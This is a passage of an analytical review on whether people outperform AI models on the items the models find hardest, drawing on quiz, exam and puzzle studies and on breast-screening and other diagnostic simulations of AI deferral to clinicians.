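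*When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) compared how difficult 228 sentences were for people and for language models. The sentences were sorted into six groups by word order, type of verb and whether misreading the sentence gave a plausible meaning. The order of difficulty of the six groups was similar for people and for both small and large models. When all 228 sentences were ranked individually, the larger models' rankings were closer to people's than the smaller models' were, probably because the larger models better separated harder from easier sentences within a group.

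Correlations across individual sentences are also harder to measure. Ten people answered each question, so if the true share correct is 37%, which was the study's average, the measured share has a standard error of 15 percentage points. That noise lowers the correlation even for a model that finds exactly the same sentences hard as people do. The average for a group of 45 sentences is much more precise, which is partly why correlations across groups look stronger.

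Pooling can also lower a correlation. In the study of seven structures, GPT-5's rank correlation with people was about 0.95 over the four garden-path structures and 1 over the other three, but 0.68 over all seven. GPT-5 did much worse on garden-path sentences than on the others, while people found both types about equally hard.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares 142 people with 46 language models on causal reasoning questions. The two groups tended to fail the same categories of question, which is the more common pattern. Among questions with the same category and phrasing, their agreement was only moderate.

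Correlations between human and model performance within one kind of question are often based on very few items. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) used 18 problems in which the solver picks which of two stories has the same causal structure as a third. The performance of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.526 with people's accuracy, but with so few problems the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.80. This was also the only significant result among eight combinations of model and prompt. If there were no real correlation, roughly one such study in five would still produce at least one result that strong by chance.

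The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the weakest match between the problems that were hard for it and those that were hard for people. Inani and colleagues suggest that this is a ceiling effect, because a model that gets nearly every problem right has too little variation in its results to show a correlation.

Some features make a question harder for models but hardly affect people. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) used 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 96.6% of the questions whose answer has its own Wikipedia article and 87.3% of the rest, while people correctly answered 41.9% and 40.5%. Questions whose answer has no article made up 11% of the questions but about 28% of GPT-4o's errors, so referring them to people would mean referring questions that are harder than usual for the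 model but about average for people. The people were playing against the clock and could answer before the question ended, so their scores are probably too low, but that should affect both groups of questions about equally.

Images had a similar effect in the German exams. On the second-year exam, students were right on 71.2% of questions without images and 64.3% of the 520 questions with them. For Mistral Large 3, a French model with downloadable weights, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 46.2%. If every image question went to an average student instead of Mistral, overall accuracy would rise from 87.8% to 90.3%. It would rise to 91.1% if students did as well on image questions as on the whole exam, so their lower accuracy on those questions removes about a quarter of the gain. Handing over the image questions would lower accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right on 97.3% of them.

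### Errors that remain when models overtake people

Early language models made many mistakes that a person could easily have corrected. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing text. It scored each question by how often people expected an average person to fail it. Models were right less often on questions that people expected to be harder, but they still failed some of the easiest ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Passing the easy questions that models failed to a person would have helped a lot. But the newer models often gave a plausible wrong answer where older ones had avoided answering, and people checking the answers often missed the mistakes.

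Recent models make fewer errors of this kind. Van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 Dutch test puzzles for *The Shared Word*, each with three clues that point to different meanings of one word. For example, the clues "football coach", "alcoholic drink" and "lawyer" lead to *advocaat*. Each puzzle received three answers from a group of nine native speakers, and 54% of all their answers were right. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, was right 88.8% of the time at its highest reasoning setting.

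The puzzles that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too. Sol solved 95.3% of the 57 puzzles that all three people solved, 93.4% of the 53 that two solved, 90.4% of the 47 that one solved, and 72.5% of the 43 that nobody solved. The only common cause van Noord and Voors found for Sol's success on the last group was a better ability to think of candidate words and check them.

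We can use these groups to calculate how accurate people were on the puzzles each model missed. The last column gives the share of the gain that remains when a system hands people exactly those puzzles.

| Model | Model accuracy | Puzzles missed, of 200 | Human accuracy on missed puzzles | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.3% | 121 | 46% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 87 | 39% | 73% |
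| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | 82 | 38% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 69.9% | 60 | 36% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 79.0% | 42 | 34% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 88.8% | 23 | 29% | 54% |

As models improve, they miss fewer puzzles, and people do worse on the puzzles the models still miss. For Sol, people would add 3.3 percentage points to the system's accuracy, instead of the 6.1 expected from their overall score. That is little more than half the expected gain, even though agreement between Sol and a single person is low (kappa of about 0.12).

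In practice, Sol would also defer to people on some puzzles that it would have solved. Each of these lowers the system's expected score, because people were right on only about 57% of the puzzles that Sol solved. If people's accuracy on those puzzles doesn't depend on Sol's confidence, deferral would help only if Sol would have missed at least 60% of the deferred puzzles. If people were instead 54% accurate whether or not Sol solved the puzzle, the threshold would be 46%. Sol misses 11% of puzzles overall, so in either case its confidence would have to predict its misses very well.

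People may do less harm than this suggests because they often know when they are stuck. The best performer among those who attempted all 200 puzzles had 79 answers initially marked wrong, and 47 of these were blanks. A system could keep the model's answer whenever the person leaves a blank, but this would not increase the number of errors that people correct.

The same problem appears in the German exams, which are professional tests. Cirkel and colleagues collected the questions without images that at least two of the leading models got wrong, 93 from the second-year exam and 323 from the fifth-year exam. Students answered 55.8% and 63.3% of these correctly, compared with 71.2% and 74.7% of all questions without images. If students do equally well on the questions a single model gets wrong, and the model hands over exactly those questions, the gain would be 78% and 85% of what students'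 accuracy on all questions without images would suggest.

But students would still be a poor backup for the best model. Gemini 3.1 Pro made only 12 errors on the second-year questions, and ten of them were among the 93. It answered 89% of that set correctly, so passing all 93 to students would lower accuracy. With students at 55.8% accuracy, deferring to them would help only if the confidence score placed those ten errors among at most 22 deferred questions out of 3,227.

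Most of the questions that were hard for the leading models were not especially hard for students. Only 12 of the 93 were also among the 128 questions that 30% of students or fewer got right, and on the fifth-year exam the overlap was 40 questions. Both overlaps were larger than chance would produce, which is about four and 20 questions respectively. Cirkel and colleagues had language models describe the fifth-year questions that were hard only for models, and the descriptions centred on choosing the appropriate next step in a realistic clinical situation. Doctors do this every day, so experienced doctors might do better than students on the questions that were hard for models.

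Some of the remaining errors may be errors in the answer key. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that explain question difficulty in GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics questions. Only about 1% of questions had a faulty reference answer, but this had the largest effect of the leading features. It raised difficulty by 3.7 on the Rasch scale, which would cut a 50% chance of a right answer to about 2%. Once models solve 99% of a dataset, questions with faulty answers could make up much of what they still fail, and would look like shared difficulty.

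Researchers can reduce this problem by checking the questions that everyone fails. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* did this, replacing fewer than 1% of its questions and adding to the accepted answers for fewer than 5%. Van Noord and Voors reviewed common wrong answers and accepted seven alternatives, which changed the scores only slightly. The 43 puzzles that nobody solved are therefore probably hard rather than faulty.

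### Predicting what people will find hard

A learned deferral rule has to estimate which questions people will get wrong. Asking a language model is an easy way to do this, but so far it works poorly. *Take Out Your Calculators* had GPT-4o predict the percentage of pupils who would get each NAEP question right. The rank correlation between the predicted and real percentages was between 0.01 and 0.15, depending on the grade.

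Wang and colleagues asked models to label college admission test questions, drawn from a pool of 1,443, as easy, medium or hard. Of these models, GPT-4.1 did best, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement that penalises larger disagreements more) of 0.578. ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on labelled questions, scored 0.625. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were for the students. A stronger model may therefore be a worse judge of what people find hard, so a rule for when a model should defer to a person will probably need records of people's answers.

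## Breast cancer screening: radiologists on exams where the AI is unsure

Unlike the image experiments and test questions, breast screening shows how specialists perform in their own work on cases that an AI was unsure about. Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women without symptoms. A radiologist reads the X-rays, called a mammogram, and either clears the exam or marks it as suspicious. If the programme decides a suspicious exam needs follow-up, it recalls the woman for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy. Sensitivity is the share of cancers the radiologist marks as suspicious, and specificity is the share of healthy women the radiologist clears.

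American programmes usually have one radiologist read each exam, while European programmes have two. Double reading improves sensitivity but doubles the workload, as *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* notes. *Decision Referral*, from the Berlin mammography software company Vara, describes the German system, in which two radiologists read every exam independently and a consensus conference discusses any exam that at least one of them marked. About 12% of exams go to the conference, 4% lead to a recall, and 0.6% turn out to be cancer.

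Cancer is so rare that a radiologist who cleared every woman would be right 99.4% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore of little use, and how much of the gain from deferral remains must be calculated separately for cancers and for healthy exams.

Screening archives are good for that calculation because they hold the decisions radiologists made in ordinary work, before any AI was involved, and the women's later outcomes. Researchers can run an AI on the old images, sort the exams by the AI's confidence, and check how well the radiologists did in each group.

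### German exams that the algorithm would have deferred

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated deferring the exams the AI was unsure about to radiologists, using data from eight German screening sites. Vara funded the study and employs several of its authors. The most demanding test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 healthy exams from two sites that had supplied no training data. The results were weighted to match the mix in real screening.

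The algorithm scores each exam between 0 and 1. It clears exams below a lower threshold, flags exams above an upper one as suspicious, and defers the rest to a radiologist. The researchers chose the thresholds on a separate validation set so that the lower one let through 3% of cancers and the upper one wrongly flagged 2% of healthy exams. The simulation used the algorithm's decision on the exams it cleared or flagged and the radiologist's original decision on the exams it deferred.

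| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Deferral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

Deferring the exams the algorithm was unsure about to radiologists gave better results than using the algorithm or radiologists alone, and the algorithm cleared 63.0% of healthy exams without a radiologist. The article plots the radiologists' results on the exams where the algorithm was confident. It gives no separate figures for the deferred exams, but these can be estimated from the totals.

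Of every 100 healthy exams, the algorithm clears 63, wrongly flags about two, and defers the other 35 to radiologists. Together they clear 94.3, so the radiologists must be clearing 31.3 of the 35, a specificity of 89%. The AI working alone clears 91.3, so it would clear 28.3 of the same 35, or 81%.

Leibig and colleagues describe the cancer rate among deferred exams as similar to the overall rate, so the deferred exams should contain about 35 of every 100 cancers. The algorithm wrongly clears three of the other 65 and flags 62. Together, the algorithm and radiologists find 89.8 of the 100 cancers, so radiologists must find 27.8 of the 35 in deferred exams, a sensitivity of 79%. The AI alone would find 22.6 of those 35, or 65%.

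| | All exams | Exams where the AI was confident | Deferred exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist sensitivity | 87.2% | 91% | 79% |
| AI sensitivity | 84.6% | 95% | 65% |
| Radiologist specificity | 93.4% | 96% | 89% |
| AI specificity | 91.3% | 97% | 81% |

Radiologists did worse on the exams that were hard for the AI, but still clearly better than the AI did. Under the two assumptions above, the surviving share is about 66% for cancers and 68% for healthy exams. If the deferred exams held 25% of the cancers instead of 35%, radiologists' sensitivity on them would be 71% and the surviving share 57%. If they held 45%, sensitivity would be 84% and the surviving share 78%. For healthy exams, the surviving share ranges from 62% to 76% if the algorithm wrongly flagged between 1.5% and 2.5% of them.

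A second calculation, which needs fewer assumptions, also supports the finding that radiologists raised more false alarms on healthy exams that the AI scored as more suspicious. Leibig and colleagues tried other values for the lower threshold, and when the algorithm cleared 73.8% of healthy exams instead of 63.0%, specificity rose from 94.3% to 95.2%. The rise can only come from healthy women whom radiologists had marked as suspicious. Radiologists had therefore raised a false alarm on 0.9 of the extra 10.8 exams cleared per 100 healthy exams, or about 8%. The rate was about 6% in the band with the next lower AI scores and about 5% in the band below that. Among the quarter of healthy exams with the highest scores, it must have been about 12% or more, since the overall rate was 6.6%.

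### Dutch exams sorted by uncertainty

In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tested a similar rule on 41,469 exams from Utrecht. The AI estimates the probability of malignancy and, separately, how uncertain that probability is. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the exam. Otherwise the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman. The study appeared in *Radiology*, and the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes it in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

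The researchers compared eight measures of uncertainty. The best was the entropy of the AI's average score for the most suspicious region of the breast. This entropy is highest when the score is neither clearly high nor clearly low. The researchers used half of the data to set the thresholds and the other half to test them.

The AI decided 38% of the exams alone. The combined system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for standard double reading. Under a rule that ignored uncertainty and deferred only the exams with the highest cancer scores, radiologists had to read 91.1% of exams to match double reading, according to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*.

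The AI's area under the curve was 0.96 on the exams where it was certain and 0.87 on the others. The area under the curve is the chance that the AI gives a randomly chosen exam with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The uncertainty measure therefore separated exams that were easier for the AI from harder ones.

The combined system's match with double reading doesn't show how well radiologists did on the hard exams. The simulation reused the radiologists' original decisions on the exams the AI deferred, so the system and double reading could differ only on the 38% of exams that the AI decided. The system would still have matched double reading if radiologists had found only one in ten of the cancers among the deferred exams.

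Radiologists appear to find a smaller share of cancers on exams where the AI is uncertain. Double reading had a sensitivity of 88.9% on the exams where the AI was certain. Its sensitivity on all exams was 72.3%, according to AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance*. The cancer rate was 9.8 per 1,000 in the certain group and 8.6 in the uncertain group, which puts 41% of the cancers in the certain group. Together, these figures imply that double reading found only about 61% of the cancers in the uncertain group. An estimate based on the cancer detection rate is slightly higher, at 64%.

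| Sensitivity | All exams | AI certain | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 72% | 89% | about 61% |
| AI, at the radiologists' specificity | 62% | 85% | about 45% |

More than four fifths of the cancers that double reading missed were in the AI's uncertain group, which held 62% of the exams. Around 57% of the gain in sensitivity remains, but this figure is rough because the AI's 45% combines results at slightly different thresholds and the radiologists' specificity in each group appears only as a point on a graph. The drop in double reading's sensitivity, from 89% in the certain group to about 61% in the uncertain one, is much more reliable. The test half held roughly 77 cancers in the certain group and 110 in the uncertain one, so chance could move each sensitivity by seven to nine points, far less than the gap.

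In an interview for Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom said that "radiologists also made more mistakes" on the exams where the AI was more uncertain.

Breast density is the most likely cause. Dense tissue and tumours both appear white on a mammogram, and women with dense breasts were more likely to be in the uncertain group. Age at diagnosis, tumour size and cancer type did not clearly differ between the groups. Radiologists and the AI read the same images, so tissue that hid a tumour from one would often hide it from the other.

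The AI confidently missed only one of the cancers that screening had caught, and radiologists also had trouble with it. The first radiologist scored the breast as normal and the second as suspicious, and the programme recalled the woman only after arbitration.

### Cancers that nobody recalled

The German and Dutch sensitivities differ partly because the two studies count different cancers. As with skin lesions, doctors seldom biopsy what they have cleared. A tumour that both radiologists miss is therefore found only at a later screening round or when the woman develops symptoms between rounds, in which case it is called an interval cancer.

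Leibig and colleagues included only cancers detected at screening, so at least one of the two radiologists had found each cancer in their data. Double reading therefore has a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and a single radiologist's sensitivity of 87.2% is the share of the pair's cancers that one radiologist found. Because the two radiologists can never miss the same cancer in these data, kappa between them on cancers is about −0.15, however much the cancers they find difficult really overlap.

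The Dutch data suggest that this overlap is strong. One radiologist found 69.2% of cancers, and double reading found 72.3%. If two radiologists each found 69.2% and missed cancers independently, at least one of them would find 91%. Arbitration overrules some correct suspicions, and some tumours may have been invisible at the time, but a second radiologist adds far less than if their misses were independent.

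Counting more of the missed cancers lowers measured sensitivity a lot. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence* uses a Norwegian archive with 739 screen-detected cancers and 208 interval cancers, or 28 interval cancers for every 100 found by screening. If the German data included interval cancers in that proportion, and the radiologists had missed them all, a single radiologist's sensitivity would fall from 87% to 68%, close to the Dutch figure. In England, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women for 39 months and put the first reader's sensitivity at 43.7%, compared with 54.1% for Google's mammography AI. The English figure is probably so much lower than the German one largely because the longer follow-up counts many more cancers as missed, including some that had probably not yet formed at the time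 of the exam.

The missing cancers could strengthen or reverse the apparent overlap in difficulty, depending on which exams they are in. Tumours too small to see would mostly be in exams that the AI confidently clears. If all the missing German cancers were of this kind, radiologists' sensitivity on the confident exams would drop to 64%, below the 79% on the deferred ones. Tumours hidden by dense tissue would mostly be in the deferred exams. The Dutch data, which count cancers that double reading missed, suggest that most of the missing cancers belong there. If five sixths of the missing German cancers were in the deferred exams, radiologists' sensitivity on those exams would be about 48%.

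The AI would also miss some of those cancers, so the share of the gain that survives might not fall as far as sensitivity does, though it could. Google's system detected 25.0% of the interval cancers in the English study. If the German algorithm detected the same share of the missing German cancers, it would match the radiologists on the deferred exams, and deferral would no longer find more cancers than the AI alone. The two-thirds estimate from Germany is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. In the Dutch study, which counts missed cancers, more than half of the gain survived, but the AI was weaker than a single radiologist, so radiologists had more room to improve on it.

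Studies of AI in screening differ in which cancers they count. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, found two studies that counted only screen-detected cancers and four that also counted interval cancers. Sensitivities from the two kinds of study are not comparable, even for the same radiologists.

### When the groups have different cancer rates

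A deferral rule can also make radiologists look better or worse by changing how common cancer is in the exams they read. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* sorted 11,998 Spanish exams by AI risk score. The low-risk group contained one cancer in 7,917 exams, the intermediate group 32 in 3,730, and the high-risk group 75 in 351. The table shows the expected results for a radiologist with 85% sensitivity and 94% specificity in all three groups.

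| AI risk group | Cancer rate | Exams marked suspicious | Marked exams that are cancer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 94.0% |
| Intermediate | 0.9% | 6.7% | 10.9% | 93.9% |
| High | 21.4% | 22.9% | 79.4% | 92.1% |

The radiologist's skill is the same in every row. The share of marked exams that are cancer (the positive predictive value) rises from almost zero to 79% because more of the exams contain cancer. Overall accuracy falls slightly in the high-risk group because this radiologist gets cancers wrong more often than healthy exams. A study that reported only these measures could find a large positive or negative effect of deferral when there was none.

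Sensitivity and specificity avoid this arithmetic problem, since each is calculated from only one kind of exam, either those with cancer or those without. The cancer rates in the Dutch groups were also close, at 8.6 and 9.8 per 1,000, so the difference between them can't explain a drop in sensitivity of more than 20 points.

A change in radiologists' behaviour is harder to rule out. Radiologists who know that an AI has removed the easy exams may expect more cancer and mark more exams as suspicious, which would raise sensitivity and lower specificity. The radiologists in the archives read hard and easy exams mixed together, without AI. Verboom and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it also applies to the German simulation. The archives also don't show whether radiologists would slow down or tire sooner if they read only difficult exams.

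### When the radiologist is the one who is unsure

Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, reversed the direction of deferral, from radiologist to AI. Four radiologists in Iran, with two to five years of mammography experience, each read 300 exams, of which 60 were cancers. They recorded a judgement, saw the AI's marks and risk score, and could then revise their judgement. They could also label an exam as uncertain. Under one of the rules the researchers tested, the AI's decision replaced the radiologist's on those exams.

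| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 54.8% | 83.6% |
| Radiologist after seeing the AI's output | 59.0% | 82.4% |
| AI decides where the radiologist is uncertain | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| Exam is suspicious if either judges it so | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| AI alone | 80.6% | 75.4% |

Letting the AI decide the uncertain exams raised both sensitivity and specificity, which suggests that the AI was useful where these radiologists struggled. (The abstract attributes the 91.1% specificity to the rule that combines both judgements, but the results table and the discussion attribute it to the rule described here.) The size of the benefit depends on how the researchers scored answers of "uncertain". In a second analysis that took these answers into account, radiologists who had seen the AI's output matched the rule's sensitivity of 70.5% but had a lower specificity, 86.5%, so the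 rule did better only on healthy exams.

The study cannot show how accurate radiologists are where an AI is unsure, because it selected exams based on the radiologists' uncertainty. It also left out every exam that experts had classed as "probably benign", a category for doubtful findings that need a follow-up in a few months. These are probably the exams that radiologists and AI models are most likely to both find hard. A fifth of the included exams were cancer cases, more than 30 times the rate in German screening.

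### Simulations that report only totals

Other retrospective studies leave the same question open as the Dutch totals. *MAMMO* (2018) trained a system to choose which of 1,000 patients a radiologist should read, and it sent 572 to the radiologist and 428 to a classifier. Together, the radiologist and classifier found 120 of the 156 cancers and cleared 803 of the 844 healthy patients. The radiologist reading everyone found 120 and cleared 802. Dividing the patients at random in the same proportion would have found only 93 cancers, so the system was evidently good at choosing patients whom the classifier could handle as well as the radiologist. The totals do not show whether the other 572 were harder than average for the radiologist.

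*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* simulated AI triage using 101 radiologists' readings of 2,652 exams. If an AI had cleared the exams with a risk score of 5 or less out of 10, radiologists would have read 47% fewer exams, and their average area under the curve would not have changed, but the cleared exams would have included 7% of the cancers. In another simulation, on British mammograms, the deferral tool CoDoC cut false positives by 25%, according to Google DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*.

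### Trials of AI triage

Prospective studies avoid the assumption that radiologists would behave as they did in the archive. The largest randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which an AI risk score determines whether one or two radiologists read an exam. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that, among 80,033 women, the AI arm found one more cancer per 1,000 and reduced the reading workload by 44.3%. *TRUST* (2026) later reported a rate of interval cancers no worse than with standard double reading. That result does not depend on who was recalled, and it makes it unlikely that AI triage leaves many more cancers undetected.

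MASAI does not measure radiologists' accuracy separately on exams that are hard for an AI. Its AI sorts exams by risk, and a high-risk exam may be an obvious cancer rather than a hard case. The number of radiologists who read an exam also depends on its risk score, so a difference between risk groups would combine the effects of exam difficulty and a second reader. The trial compares whole arms, which suits a screening programme deciding whether to adopt the system.

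Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women in which AI cleared low-risk exams with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The workload fell by 63.6%, cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Part of the increase in cancers found may come from the AI support the radiologists had. The study is good evidence for the workflow, but it doesn't show how radiologists would do on the same exams without AI.

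PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites, comes closest to the deferral in Leibig's simulation. The AI labels exams as normal or suspicious when it is confident, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that it gives no prediction otherwise. *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease* cites the programme's detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 among 260,739 women screened with AI support, 17.6% higher than in the group without it. PRAIM did not assign women to the groups at random. Its total also combines cancers that the AI pointed out after a radiologist had cleared the exam with cancers that radiologists found on exams without a prediction. Only the cancers found on exams without a prediction bear on whether exams that are hard for the AI are also hard for radiologists.

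A randomised trial could supply the missing data on how accurately radiologists read exams where the AI is unsure, without changing anyone's care. Radiologists in the control arm read every exam without AI. Researchers could run the AI on those images afterwards, group the exams by its confidence, and compare the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity across the groups, counting interval cancers as well as those found by screening. The AI could not influence the radiologists' decisions, and follow-up would reveal many of the cancers that both had missed.

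## Other medical diagnoses: clinicians on cases where the AI is unsure

Breast screening programmes record what happened to women after each exam, including some cancers that everyone missed. Few other fields have such records, so researchers compare doctors and AI models on old scans and photographs. Studies of ovarian tumours, lung disease and diabetic eye disease make this comparison on cases where the AI is unsure. Whether doctors are still more accurate on those cases depends on how good the AI is and what extra information the doctor has.

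### Doctors' errors as the AI becomes less certain

Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. Sixty-six doctors took part, half of them experts with more than five years' experience, and about 14 assessed each patient's images. The reference diagnosis came from examining the tumour's tissue, so it did not depend on anyone's reading of the ultrasound.

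The doctors made more errors on tumours where the AI was less certain. But their error rate rose more slowly than the AI's, and when the AI's certainty was low enough, they were more accurate than the AI. Deferring uncertain cases to doctors therefore still brings some of the expected gain, as it did in breast screening. Konuk and colleagues plot the two error rates but don't give the numbers, so we can't calculate what share of the gain remains.

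They also criticise the usual way of testing a model that can decline to answer, which is to count its errors only on the cases it keeps. By that measure, a model that defers every case is the best, because it makes no errors. Other studies assume how well doctors would do on the deferred cases. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, trained a model to diagnose heart attacks from hospital discharge notes. Deferring 38% of patients raised its F1 score on the rest from 0.74 to 0.88. (F1 combines the share of ill patients a model finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct.) Their score for all patients assumes that doctors diagnose every deferred patient correctly.

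Konuk and colleagues measure a joint error rate, which counts the AI's errors on the cases it keeps and the doctors' errors on the cases it defers. If the certainty score were useless, deferring more cases would move the joint error rate in a straight line from the AI's rate to the doctors'. With a useful score, the joint rate first falls below that line, then rises once the system starts deferring cases that the AI reads better than the doctors do.

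One model had its best joint F1 when it deferred 5% of patients, and another when it deferred 40%. On images from types of ultrasound machine that the AI had not seen in training, the joint system's F1 was about 4% higher than that of the AI or the doctors alone, and it needed 75% less of the doctors' time. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best certainty measure for each model after seeing its joint results. They warn that a threshold set on familiar data may not suit a new hospital.

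Chest X-rays show a similar pattern. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read the X-rays of 324 patients from Stanford's hospital system. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of two main findings: a cloudy area in the lungs (airspace opacity) and an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest. A finding counted as present if five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. The AI, CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

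Radiologists working without the AI gave higher probabilities of a finding to patients whom the AI also scored higher, both among patients who had a finding and among those who did not. Healthy patients with high AI scores therefore tended to look more suspicious to the radiologists, and ill patients with low AI scores tended to look healthier to them.

Even so, when the AI was uncertain, the radiologists' probabilities were closer than the AI's to the reference answer. This is partly because an AI probability of 50% is 50 points from the reference answer whether or not the patient has the disease, so a radiologist whose probability is even slightly on the correct side of 50% will be closer.

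A second analysis avoids this problem by using yes-or-no decisions about treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray for airspace opacity, valuing a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a missed diagnosis costs so much that the price of the radiologist's time is negligible, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases. The AI should decide the other 49% alone, because a radiologist would not improve those decisions.

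### Showing radiologists an uncertain prediction

In the same experiment, radiologists read some X-rays with the AI's probabilities. Their assessments moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the prediction helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and hurt when the AI was uncertain. A deferral system would send those uncertain cases to a radiologist.

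Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm with a model of how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment. In the version that best fits the data, radiologists give the prediction too little weight and treat it as independent of their own judgment, although both are based on the same image.

Suppose a finding occurs in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI gives 40% based on the same shadow. If the two opinions were independent, the AI's 40% would be strong evidence, because it is well above the 10% base rate, and the radiologist should go up to 86%. Since the AI's score adds no new evidence, the radiologist should stay at 50%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would go up to about 61%, which is further from the truth if the patient is healthy.

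A radiologist's opinion is therefore more useful on these cases if the radiologist hasn't seen the AI's prediction. The calculation of who should read each X-ray assigned most of the cases that involved a radiologist to one who had not seen the prediction.

### Learning where the clinician is more accurate

A hospital can use past cases to learn which AI scores should send a case to a clinician. CoDoC, the tool that cut false positives in a simulation on British mammograms, does this. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes the method.

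CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. From these it estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score, separately for ill and healthy patients. The hospital decides how to weigh missed disease against false alarms, and CoDoC defers cases to the clinician in the score ranges where the clinician does better under that weighting. For example, if clinicians were right on 80% of past cases with scores near 0.4 and the AI on 70%, CoDoC would defer new cases with those scores. When the past data include few ill patients, many different ranges fit equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

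Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Three radiologists and five commercial AI products read the X-rays. The reference answer came from Xpert, a laboratory test for tuberculosis bacteria in sputum. Radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

| AI product | AI alone: sensitivity | AI alone: specificity | With deferral: sensitivity | With deferral: specificity |
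|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 65.6% | 90.5% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 62.5% | 89.3% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 62.7% | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 67.9% | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 69.1% | 91.8% | 71.7% |

Deferring some cases to radiologists improved the first three products. With product 3, the system deferred about 26% of cases, and specificity rose by 5 points with almost no loss of sensitivity. If it deferred healthy people at the same rate as everyone else, the radiologists' specificity on the deferred cases was about 19 points higher than the AI's. The same calculation gives about 8 points for product 1 and 6 for product 2. Over all cases, however, the radiologists were no more accurate than any of these products, so they were better than the AI on some X-rays and worse on others.

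Products 4 and 5 were clearly more accurate than the radiologists. Deferring to the radiologists raised the products' specificity but lowered their sensitivity by a point or more. An AI can make the same trade on its own by raising the score at which it calls an X-ray suspicious. To test whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC use up to ten score ranges and fitted them directly to the test cases. Fitting to the test cases overstates what any real rule based on the score could achieve, but the result was still barely better than the AI alone. The radiologists may have been right on some cases these products got wrong, but the scores did not identify which ones.

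Like the breast screening simulations, these results reuse past readings, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical setting hypothetical.

A score from one AI is also an indirect guide to which cases doctors will find hard. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) separately estimated how hard retinal photographs were for doctors to grade for diabetic retinopathy. Several doctors had graded each photograph independently, and a group of doctors had then agreed on a reference grade. The error rate for each image was the share of individual doctors who disagreed with the reference grade.

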